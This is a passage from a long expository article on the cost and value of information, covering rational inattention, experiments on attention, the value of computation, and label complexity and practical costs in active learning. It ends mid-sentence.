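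Bloedel and Zhong assume that an observer can choose how to gather information. A drug company, for example, can reach a given level of confidence with one large trial, or with a series of small ones in which early results shape the later ones. Bloedel and Zhong distinguish the direct cost of each step from the indirect cost, which is the lowest expected total cost of getting the same information through any sequence of steps. A price is therefore not an indirect cost if the observer could lower it by splitting the work into stages.

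They use this to answer a common criticism of Sims's cost, that it depends on what the observer already believes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the reasoning: if a market or a physical process sets the price of information, everyone should face the same price whatever they believe. Bloedel and Zhong reply that this holds only when the observer must buy all the information at once. In Wald's test, each task has the same price for everyone, but an overseer who is nearly sure the rate is 1% expects to pay for about 107 tasks, while one who is nearly sure it is 5% expects to pay for about 64.

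Bloedel and Zhong recommend mutual information as the ideal cost of processing information. They recommend a different cost for producing it, which they call total information and which weights the log-likelihood ratios by the observer's prior beliefs. An AI developer may face both costs, since it produces information when it runs a new test and processes information when it reads last month's results.

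### What people do in the laboratory

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested these ideas with students at New York University and Columbia. Each student saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose between bets whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls, but very few did.

In the first experiment, a safe option paid 50 points towards a prize. A second option paid slightly more if 51 balls were red and less if 49 were. The researchers added a third option, which paid 100 points in one case and nothing in the other. This made it worthwhile to look carefully, and students who did sometimes found that the second option was best. If attention were fixed, a new option could only draw choices away from the existing ones. The students' choices violated that prediction, broadly as expected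 under rational inattention.

Another experiment raised the reward for a correct answer from 5 points to 40, 70 and 95. For 81% of the students, the results did not significantly conflict with the general idea that people weigh the value of information against some cost. But their accuracy typically rose more slowly than Sims's formula predicts. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* reports the same weak response in an earlier experiment.

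The last experiment varied how similar the states were. The students could tell 60 red balls from 50 more easily than 51 from 50 for the same rewards, which contradicts Sims's cost function. An experiment that varied the students' prior beliefs gave more mixed results. The cost functions that best fitted all the data made neighbouring states harder to tell apart and let accuracy respond more flexibly to rewards.

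Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, studies one such cost, based on a proposal by Hébert and Woodford. The cost is higher when the agent's choices change sharply between neighbouring states. If all states are equally likely and one option becomes steadily better along the scale, the chance of choosing that option follows an S-shaped curve, as it usually does in perception experiments. The cost proposed by Pomatto and colleagues also predicts an S-shape in the dot-counting task, so the shape alone can't show which cost is right. Bordoli and Iijima (2025), in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, drop the assumption of constant marginal costs and require only that separate observations cost no more together than the sum of their individual costs.

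These experiments measure the effort of looking at a screen that already contains the answer. They are good evidence about a reviewer's attention, but weak evidence about the price of a new laboratory measurement.

### The price of a bit and its worth

Even a correct price per bit would not show how much a bit is worth. In the earlier example of an overseer deciding whether to deploy an output, a perfect check supplied 0.47 bits at a 10% chance of harm and was worth 0.90. At a 1 in 21 chance, it supplied only 0.28 bits but was worth 0.95. At 50%, it would supply a full bit but be worth only 0.50, because she would otherwise block every output, and the check would let her deploy only the harmless half.

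On the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth asked whether a system that observes N extra bits can gain more than N bits of control over the world. He measured control by how much someone could learn about the system's randomly chosen goal from the outcome. His example of such a gain is a channel that carries a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, and so controls roughly a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen it controls about a million bits, which is 20,000 times the 50 bits observed.

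dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, accepted that there is no upper limit but asked what else the feat requires. The reply models the world as a string of bits that changes by reversible rules. For a password to work in such a world, someone or something must already have built the lock. The agent must also know the rules that connect the password to the outcome. Written out in full, those rules take more bits than the agent gains control over, although regular rules can be compressed into a much shorter description. With some kinds of rules, the mechanism also uses up prepared "fuel" bits, much as an observer who never erases uses up blank memory. And if the agent doesn't know some of the rules, they gradually scramble the bits it relies on.

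dr s therefore puts much of the cost outside the observation itself. A commenter made a similar point about a stolen password for a rich player's account in an online game. The password is valuable only to someone who already knows how to play. This doesn't rescue a fixed exchange rate between bits observed and bits controlled, because once the lock exists and the agent knows how it works, the password is worth far more than 50 other bits. The sender still pays Sims's price for only 50 bits, and would pay the same to read 50 random bits of no use to anyone.

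### The cost of deciding whether to observe

To apply any of these formulas, the observer has to work out what an observation would be worth, which takes time. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) notes that standard decision theory ignores the cost of finding the best act. Rational inattention ignores the similar cost of choosing among all possible signals. *Rational Inattention via Ignorance Equivalence* (Müller-Itten, Armenter and Stangebye, 2021) notes that this problem has a closed-form solution in only a handful of special cases. The theory seems to assume that an agent who finds it too much trouble to count red balls can solve this harder problem without effort.

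Adding the missing cost of working out whether to observe leads to a regress. The agent should first work out whether that calculation is worth doing, which takes a further calculation, and so on.

Ortega and Braun propose penalising an agent for moving away from its default behaviour, at a fixed exchange rate between utility and information. If the penalty is zero, the agent always picks the best act. As the penalty rises, the agent stays closer to its default. The penalty applies to the result of deliberation, but not to the calculation that finds the right compromise.

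Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice, minus the cost of the time the computation takes. Suppose a chess program rates its best move at 0.60 and an alternative at 0.50. Further analysis has a 20% chance of raising the alternative to 0.80 and otherwise leaves it below 0.60. Before counting the time, the analysis is worth 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.04. The program should run the analysis if the time costs less than 0.04, and otherwise make its move.

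Calculating this value exactly could take longer than the analysis itself, so Russell and Wefald used estimates. One simplification was to consider computations one at a time and stop when no single one seemed worth the time. This can end the search too early. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the failure rate is 5% rather than 1%, and considers both errors equally bad. One failure raises the odds of the 5% rate from 1:9 to 5:9, which still favours 1%. Since no single task can change her verdict, the first task has no value under this rule, and she never starts testing. Two failures would raise the odds to 25:9 and change the verdict, so a longer test may be well worth running if tasks are cheap.

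A fixed rule ends the regress because the agent follows it without asking whether it is worth following. The overseer can calculate Wald's thresholds once and use them for a thousand systems, so the computation per system is negligible. A learned policy similarly moves most of the computation into training. A developer can train a network on many past problems to predict when more thinking will help, and the network then makes each new prediction quickly.

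Neither method is fully optimal. The rule's designer also had to decide how long to work on it, and at some point simply stopped. The rule may also fit a new case poorly. If errors become a hundred times as harmful but the thresholds don't change, the overseer will stop observing too soon every time, and she can discover this only by spending more effort on the rule.

### When other people can read the result

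In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz considered a market in which observers, unlike those discussed so far, can't keep what they learn to themselves. Traders can pay to learn about the future return on an asset. In this type of model, as Dean and Neligh describe it, they receive all the information or none. The informed traders buy when the news is good, which pushes up the price, so others can learn something from the price without paying.

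When information is costly, a market price can't keep revealing all of it. If it did, traders who bought information would do no better than those who didn't, so nobody would buy it. But then the price would have no information to reveal, and a single trader who bought some could profit from it.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random changes in supply partly hide what informed traders know. In equilibrium, enough traders buy information that the gain from having it equals its cost. Suppose information costs 3 and the gain from having it is 10 times the share of traders who don't buy it. Then 70% of traders buy it. If the cost falls to 1, 90% buy it and the price reveals more, but the price reveals everything only if information is free.

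The argument applies to observations that people make only because they expect a return, which they lose if everyone else can read the result for free. It doesn't apply to what people learn in the course of other work. A farmer, for example, knows the state of her own crop whether or not she profits from knowing it.

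## How many labels active learning saves

Wald's overseer decides how many tasks to examine but not which ones. Many learners can choose both, because examples are plentiful and only the labels are hard to get. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web crawler, which can collect billions of pages quickly, though someone usually has to read a page to categorize it.

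An example's label is its correct answer, and a query is a request for a label. In passive learning, the learner draws examples at random and requests a label for each one. In active learning, it looks at the unlabelled examples first and chooses which labels to request. The goal in both cases is a rule that predicts the labels of new examples. Label complexity is the number of labels the learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence.

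### Finding a threshold

Suppose a laboratory has thousands of samples of a drug at known concentrations, spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The drug kills a bacterium above some unknown concentration, and testing a sample is expensive. The laboratory wants a threshold that misclassifies at most one sample in a thousand.

An active learner can use binary search, starting with a sample near 0.5. If the drug works there, the threshold must be lower, so the next test is near 0.25. If it doesn't, the next test is near 0.75. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold. After 10 tests the range is 1/1,024 wide, and any threshold inside it has an error below 0.001.

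A passive learner tests samples at random and needs on the order of 1,000 tests for the same accuracy. After that many tests, the nearest tested samples on either side of the threshold are each about 0.001 away on average. The learner could have predicted most of the results, since a test at 0.9 adds nothing once the drug has worked at 0.6. Each test in a binary search supplies about one bit of information, and 10 bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 positions.

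For an error of one in a million, binary search needs 20 tests and random sampling needs about a million. In general, for an error of ε, an active learner needs about log₂(1/ε) labels and a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes this as an exponential improvement. Label complexity counts only the tests, not the work of gathering the thousand or so samples the active learner chooses from and measuring their concentrations.

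### Searching for a small region

In 2005 Sanjoy Dasgupta used intervals to show how the saving can disappear. Suppose a second drug works only within a band of concentrations 0.002 wide. Predicting that the drug never works would be wrong for 0.2% of samples, so a learner has to find the band to reach an error of 0.1%.

Until a test succeeds, the learner has no reason to prefer one untested part of the scale to another. It can space its tests 0.002 apart, which takes up to 500 tests and about 250 on average. After one succeeds, the learner can find the edges of the band with two binary searches, which take about 20 more tests. Five well-spaced tests would be enough to find a band 0.2 wide, but the learner doesn't know the width beforehand. In the worst case it needs on the order of 1/ε labels, just as a passive learner does. When one kind of example is very rare, finding the first one can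 use up the whole labelling budget.

Straight lines can cause the same problem. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 mixtures of two drugs, each represented by a point in a square, and a straight line separates the mixtures that work from those that don't. If the points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. So if only one mixture works, the learner may have to test almost all of them to find it.

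Wang and Dughmi describe a general measure of this difficulty, the star number, which Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang introduced in 2015. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which some hypothesis (a candidate rule) has a rival for each example, one that disagrees with it on that example but on no other in the set. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals and for lines in a plane. If labels are free of noise and the learner can query only the examples it has, the worst-case label complexity grows like ln(1/ε) when the star number is finite and at least as fast as 1/ε when it is infinite.

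A learner that can make up its own examples can sometimes avoid the search. The laboratory could prepare mixtures for the four corners of the square. If the line crosses the square, at least one corner gives a different result from the others, and the line must cross the two sides whose ends differ. A binary search of about 20 tests along each of those sides locates the line to about a millionth of the scale. The laboratory can then usually identify the single working mixture with fewer than 50 tests in total, instead of up to 1,000. Making up examples doesn't help with intervals, because a narrow band can still be anywhere. Wang and Dughmi also note that invented examples can be unnatural or hard to interpret. A radiologist, for instance, may have no sensible answer for an artificial blend of two scans.

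Noise can force a learner to search for the rarer class even when the boundary is straight. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) considers data from a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions. If every label is correct, a learner can find the rarer class by querying points extremely far from the centre. But almost no real examples lie that far out, so the labels there could all be wrong without noticeably raising the error of the best rule. The paper gives an algorithm for the noisy case. Its search takes on the order of min(1/p, 1/ε) labels, where p is the share of examples in the rarer class, and no algorithm can avoid this. The number of other labels it needs grows in proportion to d and only slowly as ε shrinks.

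### Querying only where hypotheses disagree

Binary search relies on thresholds being in order along a line. Many problems have no obvious midpoint to query. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, trace a more general method to David Cohn and colleagues in 1994. It assumes that one of the hypotheses is always right:

1. Start with every available hypothesis.
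2. Look at an unlabelled example. If all the remaining hypotheses predict the same label, move on without buying it.
3. If they disagree, buy the label and discard every hypothesis that predicted it wrongly.
4. Stop when the remaining hypotheses disagree on a small enough share of examples, and return any of them.

The learner never discards the correct hypothesis, so when all the remaining hypotheses give an example the same label, that label is correct and the learner doesn't need to request it.

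For the drug with a threshold, the learner could go through 2,000 samples in random order and request only about 15 labels, and the thresholds consistent with those labels would span about 0.001 on average. For the drug with a narrow band, the hypotheses include a tiny band around every untested sample. Until the learner finds a sample that works, the hypotheses disagree about every new sample, so the learner requests every label and does no better than a passive learner.

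Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient, θ, in 2007 to measure how much this method can save. Take all the hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a share r of examples, and find the share of examples on which any of them disagree. Then

θ = the largest value of (share of examples in disagreement) / r, for r ≥ r₀

where r₀ is a small cut-off, usually close to the error the learner is aiming for. Thresholds within r of the best one lie up to r on either side of it, so they disagree on a share of 2r and θ is 2. With the 0.002 band, the picture changes as soon as r exceeds 0.002. The hypotheses then include very narrow bands anywhere on the scale, so they disagree about every sample, and θ is about 1/0.002, or 500. For a band 0.2 wide, θ is only about 5.

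The number of labels also depends on the VC dimension, d, which measures how rich the set of hypotheses is. It is the largest number of examples that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that, for any set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension, passive learning needs a number of labels proportional to d times a power of 1/ε.

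A phased version of the disagreement method halves the error in each phase. If the current error is r, the remaining hypotheses disagree on at most about a θr share of inputs. To reduce the overall error to r/2, the learner needs an error of about 1/(2θ) on that share, which takes on the order of dθ labels however small r is. It needs log₂(1/ε) phases, so the total is on the order of dθ ln(1/ε) labels, compared with d/ε for passive learning. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) use this approach in *Active Learning* to show that the saving is exponential whenever θ stays constant as ε shrinks. If θ is close to 1/ε, there is no saving.

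These counts exclude the computation needed to choose queries, and *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) shows that choosing them nearly as well as possible is NP-hard in general.

### Learning curves for one fixed problem

Dasgupta's result concerns the worst case, since for any label budget some band is too narrow for the learner to find. Hanneke and colleagues instead hold the problem fixed and ask how quickly the error falls as the number of labels, n, grows. With the 0.002 band, the learner may make no progress for several hundred labels, but once it finds the band, the error falls exponentially. The same is true for a band of any fixed width, although the wait depends on the width. Hanneke and colleagues call this kind of guarantee universal, whereas a uniform guarantee must hold with the same constants for every problem. For intervals, the best uniform rate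 is 1/n and the best universal rate is e⁻ⁿ.

They prove that, for labels without noise, every set of hypotheses falls into one of four groups:

| Best universal rate for active learning | Example | Best universal rate for passive learning |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as anyone specifies | Thresholds on the whole numbers | e⁻ⁿ |
| e⁻ⁿ | Thresholds and intervals on a continuous scale | 1/n |
| Faster than 1/n, but possibly only just | Straight boundaries in two or more dimensions | 1/n |
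| Arbitrarily slow | All possible rules | Arbitrarily slow |

Active learning therefore has a better rate in every group but the last. Hanneke had already proved in *Activized Learning* (2012) that any passive algorithm can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, except in trivial cases. That result holds for noise-free labels and any set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension.

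The exponential rate applies only eventually, which is a serious limitation for anyone with a fixed budget. A laboratory that can afford 200 tests may still be searching when its money runs out, before it benefits from that rate. The guarantee also allows the learner unlimited unlabelled examples.

The learner may also have a good rule before it has enough labels to confirm it. Suppose the second drug doesn't work at any concentration. The rule that it never works is then correct before the first test, but the laboratory has to run about 1,000 tests to establish that any working band is narrower than 0.001.

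### When no hypothesis fits perfectly

The disagreement method discards any hypothesis that contradicts even one label, so a mistaken label can eliminate the correct hypothesis. For example, a false result at 0.5 sends a binary search into the wrong half of the scale, and the search never returns to the correct half.

In the agnostic setting, no available hypothesis fits the data perfectly. The best one has an error of η, and the learner tries to get within ε of it. In 2006 Maria-Florina Balcan, Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford published the first active algorithm for this setting. It discards a hypothesis only when there is enough evidence that another is better. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, notes that it never does significantly worse than passive learning that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors. Analyses published in 2007 tightened the bound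 for this kind of active learning. Zhang and Zhou set it beside the passive bound, which they credit to Vladimir Vapnik's work of 1982. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the two are:

passive: d(η + ε)/ε²

active, querying where hypotheses disagree: dθ(ln(1/ε) + η²/ε²)

To see where η²/ε² comes from, suppose the hypotheses differ only on ten equally sized groups of similar examples, which together make up an eighth of all examples. The hypotheses include every way of assigning one label to each group, so d is 10. Labels elsewhere are always correct. Within each group, 60% of examples have one label and 40% have the other, and the learner has to find out which is more common. Even the best hypothesis is wrong on 40% of this eighth, so η is 0.05. Picking the wrong label for one group adds 0.0025 to the error. For an ε of 0.01, the learner can get up to four of the ten groups wrong.

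If an active learner requests 15 labels in each of the ten groups, 150 in total, and assigns each group its majority label, it has about a 96% chance of getting at most four groups wrong. Only an eighth of a passive learner's labels fall in these groups, so it needs about 1,200 labels to get 150 there.

The active learner saves labels by skipping the examples on which the hypotheses agree, but choosing examples doesn't make the noisy labels more informative. If the split were 55 to 45 instead of 60 to 40, the learner would need about four times as many labels to be equally sure of each majority. Each mistake would add only half as much to the error, so halving the excess error would take four times as many labels. In general, an active learner can't avoid a term of order dη²/ε² in the number of labels it needs.

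Even the best hypothesis may make errors because the available hypotheses are too simple, rather than because labels are faulty. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies passive learning when every example has one fixed, correct label but no hypothesis reproduces them all. Even without noise, the number of labels needed often still grows at least like 1/ε². This happens if hypotheses can differ on infinitely many inputs, as thresholds on a continuous scale can. A fixed pattern can be so irregular that it looks random to the learner, which can memorise the labels it has seen but may never see those examples again. If any two hypotheses differ on at most K inputs, memorising helps a great deal. For a fixed d, the number of labels then grows like K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, and some sets of hypotheses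 need that many.

### The saving in the noisy case

The older bound for active learning multiplies its noise term by the disagreement coefficient, θ. For η = 0.05, a θ of 20 would make that term as large as dη/ε², the main term for passive learning. The bound could therefore guarantee an improvement only for problems with a smaller θ.

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed this restriction. He introduced an algorithm with the best possible leading term, which is the part of the label complexity that dominates when ε is very small. This term doesn't contain θ or any similar quantity. For every set of hypotheses, it is smaller than the passive leading term by a factor proportional to η. With d = 10, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, apart from constants and logarithms,

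passive: dη/ε² = 10 × 0.05/0.0001 = 5,000

active: dη²/ε² = 10 × 0.0025/0.0001 = 250

The factor of 20 is 1/η, so the saving is smallest when even the best hypothesis is often wrong. If η were 0.3, the factor would be only about 3.

The leading term can't be the whole cost. When η is zero it disappears, but a learner looking for a narrow band still needs on the order of 1/ε labels. If the hypotheses allow up to d tiny regions instead of one, the learner may have to find most of them, which takes on the order of d/ε labels. The table compares this search with the two leading terms, still with d = 10 and η = 0.05:

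| Excess error ε | Active leading term | Search for d small regions | Passive leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2.5 million | 100,000 | 50 million |

At an excess error of 0.01, a learner that has to search this way needs about 1,250 labels, so it cuts the number of labels by a factor of 4 instead of 20. The search adds fewer labels than the noise term only when ε is below η², which is 0.0025 here.

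Hanneke's theorem shows that choosing labels can help in every noisy problem, settling a question that had driven about two decades of research. But the number of labels an active learner needs still grows at the same steep rate as it gets closer to the best hypothesis. Each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies both leading terms by 100, whereas a binary search without noise needs only three or four more labels.

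### Declining to answer

A learner can use many labels on questions that hardly affect its accuracy. If a group of examples is split 51 to 49, finding the majority label with 95% confidence takes about 6,800 labels. Choosing the minority label instead adds only two errors per hundred examples in the group.

*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the learner decline to predict. An abstention usually counts as slightly less than half an error, which makes it slightly better than a coin flip, so the learner doesn't need to determine which label is more likely when the two are almost equally likely. The paper's algorithm abstains only in those cases, and it needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning or active learning without abstention. It also avoids a common fault of active learners, which is to keep requesting labels for the noisiest examples because they look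 the most uncertain.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the learner that abstains has an easier task. Someone else has to decide the cases it declines. If an eighth of cases are nearly even and the learner declines them all, a million cases will produce 125,000 referrals. Abstention makes sense when a wrong answer would be serious and an expert is available, or when nobody needs an answer in the even cases. Otherwise, some of the labeling work has only moved from training to use.

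### One rule for several places

A hospital group may want one rule for reading scans that works well at all of its sites, including the worst. Zhang and Zhou study this problem for k distributions of examples, where η is now the worst-site error of the best hypothesis. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they reduce the passive bound to

(k + d)(η + ε)/ε²

and give an active algorithm that needs on the order of

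θ(d + k)(ln(1/ε) + η²/ε²) + kη/ε²

labels, where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient at any site. They also prove that the last term is unavoidable when ε is small compared with η, if the learner has to return one of the original hypotheses.

For ten hospitals, with d = 10, η = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and θ = 2, these formulas give about 12,000 labels for passive learning and 6,200 for active learning. For a single hospital, the earlier bounds are 6,000 and about 590. Adding the other nine hospitals cuts the saving from a factor of about ten to about two. The unavoidable term accounts for 5,000 of the 6,200 labels.

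A likely reason is that the learner has to compare hospitals as well as hypotheses. With one hospital, it can ignore every scan on which the hypotheses agree, because those scans can't change which hypothesis is best, but with several, mistakes on those scans still help determine which hospital has the highest error. Estimating an error rate of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 random labels per hospital, or 4,750 for ten hospitals, which is close to the 5,000 in the formula.

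## What it costs to choose the labels

Label complexity leaves out the work of deciding which labels to request. That is reasonable when labels are expensive enough. ImageNet, a dataset for training image classifiers, has roughly 15 million labelled images, and *Interactive Machine Learning* reports that 48,940 annotators spent more than two years labelling them. But choosing examples takes computation and often keeps people waiting, which can outweigh the benefit of needing fewer labels.

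### One round of active learning

In pool-based active learning, the learner has a fixed pool of unlabelled examples. It starts with a small random set of labels and then works in rounds:

1. The current model makes a prediction for every example left in the pool and scores it, usually by how unsure the prediction is.
2. The learner picks a batch of the highest-scoring examples.
3. An annotator labels the batch.
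4. The learner retrains the model on all the labels it has so far.

The total cost is

total cost = n·p + R·(S + T)

where n is the number of labels, p is the price of a label, R is the number of rounds, S is the cost of scoring the pool once and T is the cost of retraining once. If an annotator paid by the hour has nothing to do while the computer works, her wages for that time belong in S and T. A learner that samples at random never scores the pool and trains only once, so it pays n·p + T.

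In *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop* (Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok, 2012), a classifier of handwritten digits reached 96% accuracy with 2,020 labels when each batch consisted of the 20 images it was least confident about, and with 4,020 labels when the batches were random. Active learning saved 2,000 labels over 101 rounds, or about 20 per round. It was worth using only if a round of scoring, retraining and waiting cost less than labeling 20 images.

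Suppose an annotator earns $18 an hour and labels a digit in two seconds, so a label costs one cent. Each round costs 5 cents in computation and takes a minute, while the annotator earns 30 cents for waiting.

| | Labels | Cost of labels | Rounds | Computation and waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 2,020 | $20.20 | 101 | $35.35 | $55.55 |
| Random sampling | 4,020 | $40.20 | 1 | $0.05 | $40.25 |

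Random sampling is cheaper here although it uses twice as many labels, and it would be cheaper even if computation were free. Active learning becomes cheaper when the labeler is a radiologist who earns $300 an hour and takes a minute to read a scan. With the same numbers of labels and rounds, it would cost about $10,600, compared with about $20,100 for random sampling.

Larger batches reduce the number of rounds. With 200 digits per batch, active learning would beat random sampling as long as it needed fewer than about 3,400 labels. But the learner would have to choose all 200 with the same model, and many of them might be near-duplicates. In simulations of a different task, finding names in text, Clancy and colleagues saw no difference between batches of 5 and 20 sentences. The annotator can also label one batch while the computer prepares the next. This removes the wait, but the scores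 are always slightly out of date.

The standard training set for this task has 60,000 images, so scoring the whole pool 101 times takes about six million predictions, or 3,000 for each label. These predictions cost little in this example because the model is small. With a large language model, that many predictions could easily cost more than the labels.

### Why the best queries are hard to find

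Scoring examples by a single model's uncertainty is a shortcut. Algorithms with strong guarantees on label complexity usually compare many hypotheses, and some must consider every one.

Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses, one of which labels every example correctly. The pool has 1,024 examples that are each positive under only one hypothesis, plus 10 examples whose labels give the number of the correct hypothesis in binary, so querying those 10 identifies it. But the hypotheses disagree about all 1,034 examples, so a learner that picks at random among the examples they disagree about would make about 100 queries on average before reaching one of the 10. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* uses an example of this kind to show how far disagreement-based methods can fall short of the best strategy.

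A greedy learner does much better. It queries the example that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, discards the hypotheses that predicted the wrong label, and repeats. It finds the 10 useful examples immediately, but choosing the first query takes about a million predictions, one for each pairing of 1,024 hypotheses with 1,034 examples.

Like the disagreement method, the greedy method can discard the correct hypothesis because of one wrong label. Its queries are also predictable, so a few well-placed wrong labels can mislead the learner completely. The 2023 algorithm therefore gives each hypothesis a weight and reduces it by about a fifth for each wrong prediction, instead of discarding the hypothesis. It also chooses at random among many informative examples. If the weight becomes concentrated on a group of similar hypotheses, the algorithm temporarily gives that group less influence,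 so that it keeps making queries that could show the whole group to be wrong.

The result is a guarantee relative to the best possible algorithm for the same set of examples. If that algorithm needs m\* queries to reach an error close to η, the error of the best hypothesis, the 2023 algorithm needs on the order of

m\* · log|H|

queries, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Its error may be a constant multiple of η, so the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that has to get arbitrarily close to the best hypothesis.

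No efficient algorithm is likely to do much better in general. Even without noise, every wrong hypothesis has to fail on at least one of the queries, so the learner needs a small group of examples that together rule out all the wrong hypotheses. This resembles the set cover problem, where the task is to cover a list of items using as few of the available sets as possible. Finding even a roughly optimal cover is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper uses this to prove that getting within a factor of a small constant times log|H| of the best number of queries is also NP-hard. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and for a threshold on a line, binary search is both fast and close to optimal.

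The algorithm's running time is a more serious obstacle than the logarithm, because it grows with the number of hypotheses and examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only one to log₂|H| but doubles the number of predictions. A toy neural network with 100 weights that can each be on or off has about 10³⁰ possible settings, which is too many for any computer to check, even though the logarithm is only 100. A guarantee of at most 100 times the best number of queries may also be no better than random sampling.

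*Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (Zhou, Price and Nguyen, 2025) extends the approach to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a label. Because logistic regression has infinitely many hypotheses, the learner draws a sample of them and queries the example on which their predictions differ most from the average. This version has a weaker guarantee on the number of labels. The number of queries is at most a polynomial in the best possible number, multiplied by the square of the number of input features and some logarithmic factors. If the polynomial were a square, a problem that the best algorithm could solve with 100 queries might take 10,000 or more.

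*Interactive Machine Learning* instead replaces the search over hypotheses with a series of ordinary regression problems, which standard training methods can solve. This lets a learner that can abstain use exponentially fewer labels with a manageable amount of computation.

Even simple heuristics can be too slow. Clancy and colleagues found that most of the scoring methods they considered would need heavily optimised software to run on large collections of text. One of these was query by committee, which trains several models and picks the examples they disagree on. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace used a committee of ten models in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018), but left the method out of their tests on a collection of about two million words because training the committee was impractical.

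### Some labels take longer than others

The formula gives every label the same price, p. That is accurate when annotators charge by the item, but annotators paid by the hour cost more per label on hard examples, which active learning tends to pick.

Clancy and colleagues saw this in simulations where a model learned to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. All but one of the several scoring methods they tried favoured longer sentences. Active learning was clearly ahead of random sampling when they counted the sentences labelled, but its advantage was much smaller when they counted words. With one common method, there was no visible difference until several thousand words had been labelled, when active learning moved ahead.

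The number of words is also an unreliable measure of annotation time. Clancy and colleagues asked eight people at MITRE, an American research organisation, to spend 35 minutes correcting a model's labels in whole documents and 35 minutes correcting them in separate passages. Separate passages seemed to improve the model more per word, but whole documents improved it slightly more per minute. The researchers warn against relying on their statistical test for this difference. Whole documents were likely faster to work with because the reader already knew the context, which is usually missing in active learning because it presents isolated sentences.

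A learner could allow for these differences if it could predict how long each example would take. In 2008, Burr Settles, Mark Craven and Lewis Friedland timed annotators on several language tasks and trained a model to predict the times. On one task, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real times. They then selected the sentences that seemed likely to improve the learner most per unit of time, but according to Clancy and colleagues, this saved no time when people did the work. Settles and his colleagues blamed the difficulty of predicting times for new material. Differences between annotators may be part of the reason, since passages in the MITRE data that were slow for one person were often quick for another.

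Haertel, Ringger and colleagues had more success with a similar idea, which they call return on investment. Suppose one sentence should reduce the error by 3 units and take 60 seconds to label, while another should reduce it by 2 units and take 20. An ordinary active learner picks the first, but one that also considers time picks the second, because three sentences like it would reduce the error by about 6 units in the same minute. The method reduced the total cost of annotation on a task of labelling English words as nouns, verbs and so on.

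MITRE found no benefit from active learning after changing how it measured cost, so it decided to leave active learning out of its annotation software. This is weaker evidence than a direct trial would have been, because the experiment with eight people compared documents with passages, not active learning with random sampling. These studies also predate modern language models, so the models they used are outdated. Their point about annotators is less likely to become outdated, because a person still needs longer for a difficult sentence, whatever model selected it.

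### When the model changes

A labelled dataset often outlasts the model used to select its examples. Lowell and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a different model on the data. They used three kinds of text classifier, four datasets and three ways of scoring examples, and compared each actively chosen training set with a random one of the same size.

Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases when the same model chose the examples and learned from them, but in only 37.5% when one model chose the examples and another learned from them. In one test, a classifier had to separate subjective statements from objective ones. Its accuracy was 86.7% after training on random examples and 87.6% on examples it had chosen itself, but only 85.8% on examples chosen by another kind of neural network.

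The outcome also depended on the task. For finding names in text, active learning was consistently better than random sampling, even when the selected data was used to train a different model. For text classification, at least one scoring method beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size. It wasn't always the same method, so a developer who has to choose one beforehand can't count on beating random sampling that often.

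These results are from 2018 and are dated, because the classifiers were small and most developers would now start from a large pretrained model. Different pretrained models may agree more about which examples are useful, but the 37.5% figure doesn't show whether they do. The formula still applies to a developer who expects to train five successive models on the same labels and has to weigh a small gain for the first against possible losses for the other four. Labeling randomly chosen examples is safer because the choice doesn't depend on any model's weaknesses.

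### Choosing data for language models

Developers often adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on relevant examples. Many of these examples already have answers, so selecting a subset doesn't save any labeling. It reduces the computation needed for training, but selection also uses computation, so the total falls only if selection uses less than it saves.

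Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, trained more than 600 models to find out. They started from Llama models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and selected from a collection of about 100 million tokens, or pieces of words. They compared random selection with methods that used very different amounts of computation:

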